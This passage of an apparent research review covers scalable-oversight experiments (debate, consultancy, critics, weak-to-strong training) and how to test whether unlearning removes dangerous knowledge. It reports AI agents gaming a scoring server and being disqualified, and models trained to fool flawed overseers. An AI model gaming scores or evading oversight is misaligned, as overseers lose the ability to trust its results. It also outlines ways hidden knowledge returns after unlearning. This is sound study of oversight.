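The main experiment gave people much more opportunity to check GPT-4's answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they estimated the probability of each option, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Freelancers with the list scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without it.

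Participants were more confident in the model's answer after the research, even when the answer was wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research did give them some information about which answers were right. Many participants said they trusted the answer because they had found nothing against it. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The lists of suggested questions were a poor guide, since experts judged that only 39% of the questions would help a non-expert discover the model's mistake. Confidence in wrong answers also rose among a second wave of participants, who earned $15 for each question they got right.

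Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what people already believe, but their experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. It is partly reasonable to trust an answer more after a search turns up nothing against it, and some questions may mislead anyone who researches them. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign some people to research the question before seeing the model's answer.

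The researchers separately recruited ten people to work with web search alone, and this group also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people who saw the model's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers may have pulled everyone towards the model's own accuracy, including people who would have done better without them, but ten people from outside the randomised groups are too few to establish that.

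The researchers add that their results provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. They tested two simple kinds of help, with lay people and very hard questions. Experts might be better at resisting a wrong answer.

### Measures that expose deference

Overall accuracy hides deference to the model, so a study should report accuracy on the questions where the model is wrong. But this score doesn't distinguish evaluators who already knew the answers from those who detected the errors. The evaluator in the invented case got 12 of the model's 30 errors right, all on questions she already knew. Another evaluator who knew none of the answers but detected 12 of the errors would have the same score. To tell them apart, researchers need each evaluator to answer alone first. They can then count how many model errors she corrects on questions she couldn't answer, which is 0 of 18 for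 the first evaluator and 12 of 30 for the second.

The researcher can also use these first answers to compute a stricter baseline without collecting more answers. To do this, the researcher replaces each answer the evaluator was unsure of with the model's answer and scores the result. If a method can't beat that score, the evaluator could have done as well without it.

Errors become scarce as models improve. A model that is right 95% of the time makes only two or three errors in 48 questions. Adding participants doesn't solve this, because they all see the same few errors. The researcher can add questions that the model gets wrong, but then the model is less reliable in the study than in real use. Evaluators who know this will trust it less than they normally would.

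Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, can show when evaluators trust the model too much. In the 2022 experiment, the weighted vote gave 99% confidence on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions but was right on 81% of those. Good calibration doesn't rule out deference, though. If a model is right 70% of the time, an evaluator who accepts every answer with 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated but catches none of the model's errors. In the preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the group that deferred more had the better calibration score because the model was usually right. Studies should therefore report evaluators' confidence separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

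Results by difficulty are informative because the benefit of selective deference depends on how much the evaluator already knows. If the model is right 70% of the time and she defers to it only when she doesn't know the answer, she beats it by 12 percentage points if she knows 40% of the answers, by 3 points if she knows 10%, and not at all if she knows none. A method that helps people find errors should still give them some lead over the model on questions that hardly anyone can answer alone.

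### Specifying software

Most work that people give to models has no answer key. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi et al., 2026) applies sandwiching to an open-ended task in which someone with no software training has to specify a website. She might start with a single sentence, such as "I want a site for sharing recipes." A model expands this into a detailed requirements document, which may differ from what she had in mind.

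Their system breaks the job into a tree of small decisions. At each branch she chooses between options, ranks them, or replies that she doesn't care or doesn't know. The system summarises her answers so far, revises the remaining branches and continues until it has covered them all. A model then writes the document from her answers.

To score the result, the researchers built a target document from a real website for each of 37 test cases and split it into separate requirements. The score is the share of these requirements that the new document meets.

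| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The 54% improvement in the abstract compares the tree with free conversation on Gemini alone. Free conversation did worse on Gemini than asking no questions, and the tree's gain over the coding tool is 19%. The 54% figure also depends on how one averages the document's five sections. A plain average of the published section scores gives a 31% gain over free conversation.

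In these tests, a language model, DeepSeek-R1, played the non-expert user and could see the target document. In a separate check, human annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, and the simulated user matched their answer in 68% of those cases. A real customer may find the questions harder because she has no finished specification to consult. Zhou and colleagues also hired one person, who worked through ten cases, and the score rose as that person answered more questions. They don't report how the same person would have done in free conversation.

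A language model also did the scoring instead of the expert. Three models agreed with one another on 87 to 90% of judgements, but models can make the same mistakes. Human annotators found only 0.5% of the listed requirements unreasonable, which is better evidence for the list than for the scoring.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the system to ask better questions. When the only reward came from the simulated user, for questions relevant to that user, the average score rose from about 0.53 to 0.54. Adding rewards based on the target document raised it to 0.56, but this breaks the rule that the expert's knowledge enters only at the end.

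The equivalent of plain deference in this task is accepting whatever the coding tool writes from the first request. The tree beat this baseline by 0.19 with GPT-5 but by only 0.02 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study has no condition in which an expert steers the model, so nobody can calculate how much of the gap the method recovers. The study tests whether a user can convey what she wants, which is a different skill from noticing when a capable model has done the work badly.

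## Sandwiching with a weaker model as the evaluator

Experiments with people are slow. The 106 freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers worked over several weeks, and testing another oversight method means recruiting and paying people again. Researchers therefore often ask whether a weaker language model could replace the non-expert, a set-up they call artificial sandwiching. Once it works, they can test a new method in a few hours.

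### When a model can stand in for a person

Like a human evaluator, the weaker model must be unable to solve the task alone but able to follow an argument about it. If it can't follow the argument, a failure may be due to the weaker model's limits rather than the oversight method.

The two models also need different aims. If the stronger one is better at the task and willing to help, the weaker one should just accept its answer, which involves no oversight. Some methods create a conflict by making one model argue for a wrong answer. With other methods, researchers have to train or prompt the stronger model to be unreliable, and the result depends on how realistic that unreliability is.

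Even when these conditions hold, replacing human evaluators with a weaker model misses much of what happens when people do the job. People get tired, skim long texts and cling to what they already believe, but they also improve with practice. A model that starts each question afresh doesn't do these things in the same way, and it has weaknesses that people may not share. Researchers also get no practice at writing instructions for human evaluators or designing the interface they use.

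Using a weaker model as the evaluator can also leave out the task of conveying a goal to the capable system, which is much of the difficulty in supervising one. A judge that only picks between two given answers never has to do this. The simulated customer in the website experiment came closer, although it could see the finished specification. A good result with a model evaluator is therefore best treated as a reason to try the method with people.

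### Lack of skill and lack of information

Researchers handicap a model evaluator either by choosing a less capable model or by withholding information from it, such as the story a question is about. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), argues that withholding information is a poor substitute for using a less capable model.

A judge who can't see a story may need only one genuine quotation to settle why a character left home. When checking whether a proof is valid, the judge may have every line in front of it and still miss a gap in the reasoning. A method that works by bringing out hidden evidence could succeed on the story and be useless on the proof, so a study should report whether its judge was limited by missing information or by weaker reasoning.

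### Debate, consultancy and judging the answer alone

Researchers compare three procedures in most of these experiments.

- In answer-only judging, the judge sees the problem and a proposed answer, and decides whether the answer is right.
- In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer. In some versions the judge can question it between rounds.
- In debate, two models argue for opposing answers over several rounds, and the judge decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute.

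*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that consultancy resembles ordinary use of a chatbot, because a user usually has one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it. Two forms of consultancy serve as baselines for debate. In many experiments, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. In open consultancy, the consultant defends its own answer, so the same judge scores 80% if that answer is right 80% of the time. A debate that leads judges to the right answer 70% of the time would beat the first baseline but not the second.

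*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the best-known experiments with model judges, which date from 2024. Khan and colleagues tested questions about stories that the judge could not read, and found that debate helped. Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem, and found much smaller gains over consultancy. Debate did not consistently beat judges who answered directly. The difference suggests that part of the earlier benefit came from debaters quoting the hidden story.

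### Adding a critic

Elasky and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the judge sees everything, and let the models choose their own positions. A proposer solves a problem. A critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. The two then give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

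The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. A program can check the answers to both.

The metric was macro-F1, which penalises a judge that approves everything. The F1 score for one kind of verdict combines the share of those verdicts that are right with the share of the true cases that the judge finds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 70%, but its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

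| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Debate minus consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |

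The first three gains are statistically significant. The last two results are compatible with no effect, and the samples were large enough that a gain of more than about three to five points is unlikely. Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. When the verdicts serve as rewards in training, accepting fewer wrong solutions is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones, because a model rewarded for bad work learns to produce more of it.

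A forum post about the study, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes a faulty program that the judge rejected only with the critic's help. The program had to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number $s$. It checked only that $s$ was not smaller than $n$, but the smallest possible sum is $2n-1$. With three nodes, for example, $s = 3$ passes the check even though the sum must be at least 5. Without the critic, the judge worked through the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. The critic named the missing bound and gave the failing case, which the judge could check in a few steps.

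### Why the first message was enough

The later speeches rarely changed the verdict. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first message agreed with judges of the full debate in 94 to 99% of cases. More argument from one side didn't help either. A second independent consultant raised the score by 2 points in the larger Qwen pair, which could be chance, and lowered it by nearly 6 in the smaller one.

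Elasky and colleagues then reran the judging for the largest Qwen model's solutions, changing either the judge or its instructions.

| What the judge sees | 35B judge | 35B judge, simpler instructions | 122B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution alone | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 |
| Solution and its defence | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Solution and critic's first message | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 |

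With a critic, the score stays near 0.84 whichever model judges, so the gain varies only because the baseline score without a critic varies. Half of the smaller judge's 14-point gain disappears under simpler instructions, because the original ones told the judge to be sceptical, which made it reject too many correct solutions when it had no critic. With a judge as capable as the debaters, the gain falls to 3 points.

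In all three successful pairs, the judge's score was also within 3 points of the critic's. A developer who used the critic's verdicts directly would have got nearly the same score. The judge and critic might still err on different problems. A judge that checks the critic's claims would also be valuable if the critic were sometimes dishonest, but the critic had no incentive to be dishonest in this experiment.

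### When debate doesn't help

Debate's success depended on the critic being better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic's lead over the judge was slightly negative for gpt-oss and under one point for the small Qwen pair. Every debater in the study was better at checking solutions than at producing them, as models often are, but that advantage didn't predict where debate would work.

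The judges in those pairs also checked less for themselves. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B did some verification of its own in 67 to 82% of cases without a critic and in 16 to 31% with one. In one case, the critic correctly objected that a program gave a wrong output when the input was zero. The judge rejected the objection on the mistaken basis that the code handled zero separately.

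Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend two checks before using debate on a new kind of task. The developer should measure, on a small sample with known answers, whether the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does alone, and then read transcripts to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims or only summarises them. The advice is sensible, but it rests on five pairs. The researchers acknowledge that the pairs where both conditions failed were also the less capable ones, so they can't separate the effect of these conditions from that of general ability.

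### People and models judging the same debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested the substitution more directly in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by giving people and models the same debates. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. Across five conditions, 507 people took part.

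People who read a debate improved significantly, from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while people in the consultancy condition went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. The published percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the final scores differ by 9 points with a standard error of nearly 8. Two other groups also read debates and then discussed them. Across all three debate groups, about 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48% to 59% before any discussion, which is clearly better than guessing.

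The models responded differently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell significantly, from 72.3% to 47.5%. But most of these judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than the people did and hardly qualify as non-experts on these questions.

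Carro and colleagues also instructed the models to hold a false belief about the topic, to make them more like mistaken people. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose correctly 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. It's doubtful that this imitates human stubbornness, because a model that sticks to an assigned belief may only be following its instructions. The study gives good reason not to assume that model judges will react as people do, but it doesn't show whether a model that started with the same knowledge as the participants would also have reacted differently from them.

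### Letting the advisers settle it

If a weak judge can't decide between two expert arguments, the experts could try to agree first. Jiang and colleagues presented a procedure in July 2026 in which two models that gave different answers look for the point that causes their disagreement. In each of up to five rounds, either model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker judge then reads the discussion and answers the question.

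The researchers used 620 cases from three collections of expert-level questions. In each case, exactly one of the two models had been right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The more accurate consultant alone | 64.6% |

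One of the two proposed answers was always right, so a judge choosing between them at random would score 50%. Debate did no better than that. Disagreement resolution scored 13 points higher, but always choosing the more accurate model's answer would have scored higher still. In each pair, the same model was more accurate throughout.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also contributed very little, accepting the advisers' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues describe the procedure as largely insensitive to the judge and present this as an advantage for weak judges, but it also means that the judge almost never overruled a wrong agreement. On the hardest collection, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 ended up agreeing on a wrong answer in about 60% of cases, and the judge would have done much better with their separate opinions. The study usefully tests whether honest advisers can resolve a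 dispute, but it provides little evidence about supervising them.

### How a wider gap changes the result

The experiments so far each used a few pairs of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, matched many models against each other to estimate how success depends on the gap in ability. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer's rating in a game is $E_G$ and its opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer's chance of success is

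$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

An overseer rated equal to its opponent succeeds 50% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower succeeds one time in eleven. Each model also has a general rating, taken from a public site where users vote for the better of two replies. The researchers fitted curves showing how a model's rating as overseer or opponent rises with its general rating.

In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no more successful against them. Results were similar on two other question sets. On a fourth, neither the judges' nor the debaters' ability made much difference.

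Engels and colleagues used these fits to study a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of four steps that each succeed 90% of the time would succeed 66% of the time. With the best number of steps and a general gap of 400 points, they calculate a success rate of 51.7% for debate and far lower rates for the other three oversight games they tested. All four rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger.

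The 51.7% needs to be compared with chance. A judge guessing between two answers is right half the time, so a success rate near 50% in a single debate would show very little benefit from oversight. The calculation also extends straight lines fitted to models available in early 2025, and Engels and colleagues assume that both debaters really oppose each other. The result is better evidence that oversight weakens as the gap grows than of the success rate at any particular gap.

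### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Another design gives the weak model no help. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) introduced weak-to-strong training, in which a weak model labels examples, making some mistakes, and researchers fine-tune a stronger model on those labels. They then test whether the stronger model outperforms the weak one.

A student model can outperform its weaker teacher because it may already have most of the ability and need the labels only to show it which task to do. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, a student that learns the general pattern can exceed 80% accuracy. But if the teacher always mistakes confident answers for correct ones, the student may learn that mistake as part of the task.

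Researchers score the result by the performance gap recovered, which is 0% if the student only matches the teacher's accuracy and 100% if it matches the accuracy of a student trained on true labels.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an attempt to use models to improve such training. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. Two human researchers had spent seven days on four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. If the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, those two figures would correspond to accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%.

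The two sides did not put in equal effort, so the comparison doesn't measure relative skill. A second problem is that the agents could submit each idea to a server and receive a score based on the true labels, so those labels guided the whole search instead of being used only for the final evaluation. Some agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the intended problem, and Anthropic detected and disqualified those entries.

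Results on new tasks are therefore more informative than the 0.97, which came from chat data. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics and made programming worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. A method can thus nearly close the gap on two small models without a detectable benefit on a commercial one. However, Anthropic tried only one method with a simple way of scoring, so the result doesn't show that the approach fails on large models.

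### Models that aren't trying to mislead

The proposers in Elasky and colleagues' study tried to solve the problems, and the advisers in Jiang and colleagues' study tried to find the truth. Even when researchers told a debater to defend a false statement, they had not trained it to win. An oversight method that works under these conditions might work only because nothing in training rewarded the model for undermining it.

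*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes a way to test this. The researchers trained a small language model to give clues in a word game and simulated overseers with known flaws. A flawless reference overseer supplied the true score. In some runs, they rewarded the model for scoring well with the flawed overseer and badly with the reference one. If the model still gives good clues with this reward, the oversight method is probably robust.

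With the simplest form of oversight, the added incentive often lowered the quality of the clues considerably but changed the flawed overseer's estimate of it much less. An ordinary test would have missed much of this weakness. When a trained critic assisted an overseer that tended to overlook problems, the incentive made almost no difference. But neither a critic nor a consultant helped an overseer whose comparisons were skewed.

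The game is far simpler than real supervision, and the researchers chose the flaws. The approach still applies to other sandwiching experiments, because they have a reference answer that the incentive can be built from. Researchers who use it should explain which weakness of the overseer their method makes up for, and why it would do the same outside the experiment.

### Errors that judge and model share

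Two models trained on similar data may have learned the same falsehoods. In each of the five pairs studied by Elasky and colleagues, both models came from the same developer, and the critic was a copy of the proposer. Most of the critic's errors were approvals of wrong solutions, as one would expect if the critic and proposer tended to miss the same mistakes. Jiang and colleagues excluded every question that both advisers got wrong, and on these questions no disagreement between the advisers warns the judge.

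Carro and colleagues provide some evidence that using a variety of models as judges helps. They had panels of seven model judges discuss a debate after reading it. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong answer 8.6% of the time. In panels drawn from several developers' models, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong answer 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58% to 64% but did not improve the single-model panels' accuracy. The mixed panels also had invented personal backgrounds in their instructions and had more knowledge to begin with, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

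A researcher with an answer key can measure how often the proposer and the judge are wrong on the same questions. If the proposer is wrong on 30% of questions and the judge, working alone, is wrong on 20%, both should be wrong on 6% if their errors are unrelated. A much higher figure means the judge tends to fail on the questions the proposer gets wrong, where it is most needed. Difficult questions raise the overlap for any two judges, so the researcher should repeat the calculation with a model from another developer as the judge and, ideally, with a few people.

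### Judgements on which experts disagree

All the model-judge experiments above score verdicts against an answer key, but the work people most want to supervise often has none. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may differ. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, while deciding how much an experiment on a model organism reveals about the next commercial model is a fuzzy one. The researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that human judgement on fuzzy questions is often systematically wrong.

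Debate is supposed to help by narrowing a large question to a small one that the judge can check, like the missing bound in the tree problem. In research, the small question may be as contentious as the large one. Elasky and colleagues had a related difficulty in pilot debates on mathematics. Models often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps, so a critic could refute a step without showing that the answer was wrong.

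Combining the small judgements is also hard. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe. If we treat the papers as independent, together they are strong evidence of safety. But if all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, the risk is much higher than that evidence suggests, even though each paper reports its results accurately. The same problem arises when the reviewers are copies of one model.

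They propose two kinds of test with known answers. One uses questions that an expert can judge and a non-expert can't, as ordinary sandwiching does. The other uses research projects that finished after the model's training data ended, so the outcome is on record but the model hasn't seen it. The outcome shows which prediction came true, but a well-reasoned prediction can still turn out wrong, so researchers would need many projects to tell good judgement from luck.

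## Deciding what counts as removing a capability

If people can't reliably supervise a model, its developer may prefer to remove its dangerous capabilities altogether. Researchers usually use a low test score to show that a capability is gone, but a model can score low for reasons other than having lost the knowledge.

### Four explanations for one low score

Suppose a model answered 65% of a set of four-option questions correctly before unlearning and 28% afterwards. Guessing would give 25%.

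| Outcome | What has happened | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model could answer but declines | Answers return when researchers switch off its refusals |
| Suppression | The knowledge no longer shows in the output but remains in the weights | Answers return after a little fine-tuning on something else |
| Removal | The weights no longer hold the knowledge | The model relearns no faster than one that never knew it |
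| General damage | The model has become worse at everything | Unrelated scores fall too, or the text stops making sense |

Several of these can happen at once. In an example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), a model did badly on the forget set because its output had degenerated into lists of words, such as "always" repeated. The score can also mislead. In another example, the overlap between the model's reply and the correct answer fell from 1.00 to 0.20, but the reply still said that the author wrote in English, which was the fact being tested.

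Refusal is the easiest explanation to test. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a small study by one researcher, examined six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one of them, deleting a single direction from the activations cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%. The biology score did not improve, so something other than refusal was keeping it low.

Researchers disagree about what removal should mean. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for making a model match one retrained without a precisely specified set of data, called the forget set. This definition suits a request to delete someone's personal data but works less well for a dangerous capability, because a model could meet it and still have learned the dangerous facts from the remaining data.

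Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal fact by fact. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949, ordinary training would have produced different weights. After complete removal, nothing in the weights should depend on which year is true. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $U$ for the unlearning procedure and $Y$ for the answer, their condition is that the mutual information is zero:

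$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0 .$$

The definition covers only facts that cannot be inferred from other knowledge. Researchers cannot calculate this quantity for a real model, so they have to estimate it with tests.

### Facts, skills and the WMDP benchmark

A fact is a single piece of information, such as a date, while a skill, such as debugging, applies to cases the model has never seen. Yoon and colleagues give an example of how a test of facts can miss a skill. A developer trains a model on a dataset of mathematical reasoning that the developer had no right to use, then has to make the model unlearn it. The model may fail every question from the dataset and still be better at mathematics from having trained on it.

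*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger's forum post about his study with Deeb, argues that most skills also depend on information that could in principle be removed. For instance, a model can't write Python without knowing its syntax. But Roger sees no way for removing information to stop a model from using permitted knowledge for a forbidden purpose. A model that can help students with security exercises can probably help criminals with similar tasks.

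The usual measure of dangerous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Experts wrote its four-option multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. An early version had 4,157 questions, and the version described in *ICCU* (2026) has 3,668.

Publishing the most dangerous facts would help attackers, so WMDP's questions cover material close to them: earlier steps in the same line of research, less sensitive neighbouring topics and individual components. A WMDP score is therefore a proxy for knowledge of more dangerous facts, which is itself a proxy for the ability to cause harm.

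Li and colleagues tested the first substitution with 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. This similarity is good evidence that WMDP scores track more dangerous knowledge, but the withheld questions had the same format as the public ones, so the result can't show how the models would do on another kind of task.

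The second substitution is weaker. Li and colleagues say that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps needed for a weapon, while one with a low score probably lacks the knowledge. The inference from a low score is reasonable for an ordinary model but much less safe after unlearning, because researchers have trained the model in a way that lowers the score.

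The result also depends on how researchers read the model's answer. Li and colleagues take whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability. A model that would refuse in a written reply can still give the right letter the highest probability, so this scoring may miss a refusal.

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) put an optimised string of text before the biology questions. An unlearned model then scored 53.9% when they compared letters and 26.3% when it had to write the answer. The first score suggests that the knowledge came back, but the second suggests that it did not.

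The study of six unlearned models found a similar problem. The researcher read small samples of the models' explanations for correct answers. Only 40 to 47% of the explanations supported the answer when an intervention had made it correct, compared with 60 to 63% when the answer had been right all along. The second figure is also low because the unlearning did lasting damage, which accounts for part of the problem.

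### From plain questions to fine-tuning

Asking the benchmark's own questions is the weakest test, since the unlearning method was tuned on them. A stricter test rephrases or translates them. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), unlearning in one language does not necessarily carry over to others. These tests need only the model's outputs. A correct answer shows that the model still has the knowledge, but a wrong answer is only weak evidence of removal, because the model might answer correctly if asked another way.

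Researchers who have a model's weights can also test whether ordinary changes bring the knowledge back. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) notes that the knowledge can return when developers store the weights at lower precision, which they often do to save memory.

Fine-tuning on unrelated data is a stronger test. The study of six models used school mathematics problems. One model's biology score rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the 73.2% it had before unlearning, while its score on the MMLU exam questions fell by three points. The mathematics problems can't have taught it the biology, so the knowledge must have remained in the weights.

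In another of the six models, the biology score rose from 26.4% to 54.1%, but the MMLU score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%. Since 24.9% is no better than guessing, the unlearning had damaged the whole model and the fine-tuning repaired it. The researcher treats this case as confounded. It is poor evidence that the method affected only biology, but the model's knowledge of biology had evidently survived, because the model could not have learned it from mathematics problems.

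In the strongest of these tests, researchers fine-tune the model on some of the removed facts and then ask it about the others. If unlearning taught the model to avoid a whole topic, training it to answer questions on part of that topic should also stop it from avoiding the rest.

### The held-out-facts test

Deeb and Roger designed this last test to separate hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. It has five steps.

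1. Collect facts that the model knows and that don't help anyone guess one another.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Divide them at random into a training part $T$ and a held-out part $V$. Deeb and Roger used 628 facts for $T$ and 157 for $V$.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on $T$.
5. Measure its accuracy on $V$.

If the facts are independent, the answers in $V$ can't be inferred from $T$. A model that gets them right must have kept that information in its weights, so the unlearning only hid it.

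If the fine-tuning text contains the answers to the test questions, the test may only measure what the fine-tuning taught. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) criticises an earlier study for fine-tuning a model on the first three Harry Potter books and then testing it on questions those books answer, such as who Harry's friends are. In their own experiment, Hu, Fu and colleagues removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from the fine-tuning text. Before fine-tuning, the unlearned model answered a question about her with "Emily". Afterwards, it gave her full name.

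Independent facts are hard to collect. Deeb and Roger kept only 785 of the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, after removing near-duplicates and questions that test a skill. The method doesn't work for skills because practice at predicting one program's output helps with predicting the next. Small mistakes in a dataset can also change the results. In an early version of a dataset of invented people and birth years, a few names appeared more than once, and fine-tuning seemed to recover information that the unlearning had removed. With unique names, most of that recovery disappeared for two of the three unlearning methods.

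Their main results are for Llama 3 8B. They used ordinary sentences to unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions for fine-tuning and testing, so a method could not pass by blocking the facts in only one format. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after fine-tuning, divided by the original model's accuracy on $V$ after the same fine-tuning.

| Method | How it works | Facts from pretraining | Invented birth years |
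|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | Raises the error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set | At least 88% | Below 35% |
| RMU | Disturbs the activations on the forget set and preserves the others | At least 88% | High |
| Random incorrect answers | Trains the model on false versions of the facts | At least 88% | Below 35% |

The 88% recovery rate is the recovered accuracy divided by the original accuracy, not the share of lost accuracy that was recovered. If the original model scored 65%, an 88% recovery rate would mean a score of 57%, which is about 80% of the way from guessing (25%) to the original score. A model that only guessed would still have a recovery rate of 25/65, or 38%. The results in the third column cover historical dates, MMLU questions and the filtered WMDP questions, for models whose accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. Deeb and Roger could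 still recover the historical dates when they made the unlearning with RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%.

The birth years behaved differently, probably because Deeb and Roger had to teach them to the model just before removing them. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, also found that models forget recently taught facts faster than knowledge from pretraining. According to the paper, removing recent facts can also do less damage to the rest of the model, because returning to the weights from before the extra teaching would erase only those facts. No such earlier model is available for older knowledge. Tests on freshly taught facts can therefore make a method look better than it is.

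Deeb and Roger also checked that their test can detect knowledge they had hidden on purpose. They taught a model birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the layers that had learned the facts did not change. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning on other birth years brought it back to 83%. It is less clear whether the test would work as well on knowledge hidden in other ways.

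In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), fine-tuning on a smaller share of the facts, 10% of the forget set, raised accuracy on the rest from 0% to more than 60% in the worst case.

### A model that never saw the material

Suppose the model that fell from 65% to 28% scores 58% on the held-out facts after fine-tuning on the others. It has recovered

$$\frac{58-28}{65-28} = \frac{30}{37} \approx 81\%$$

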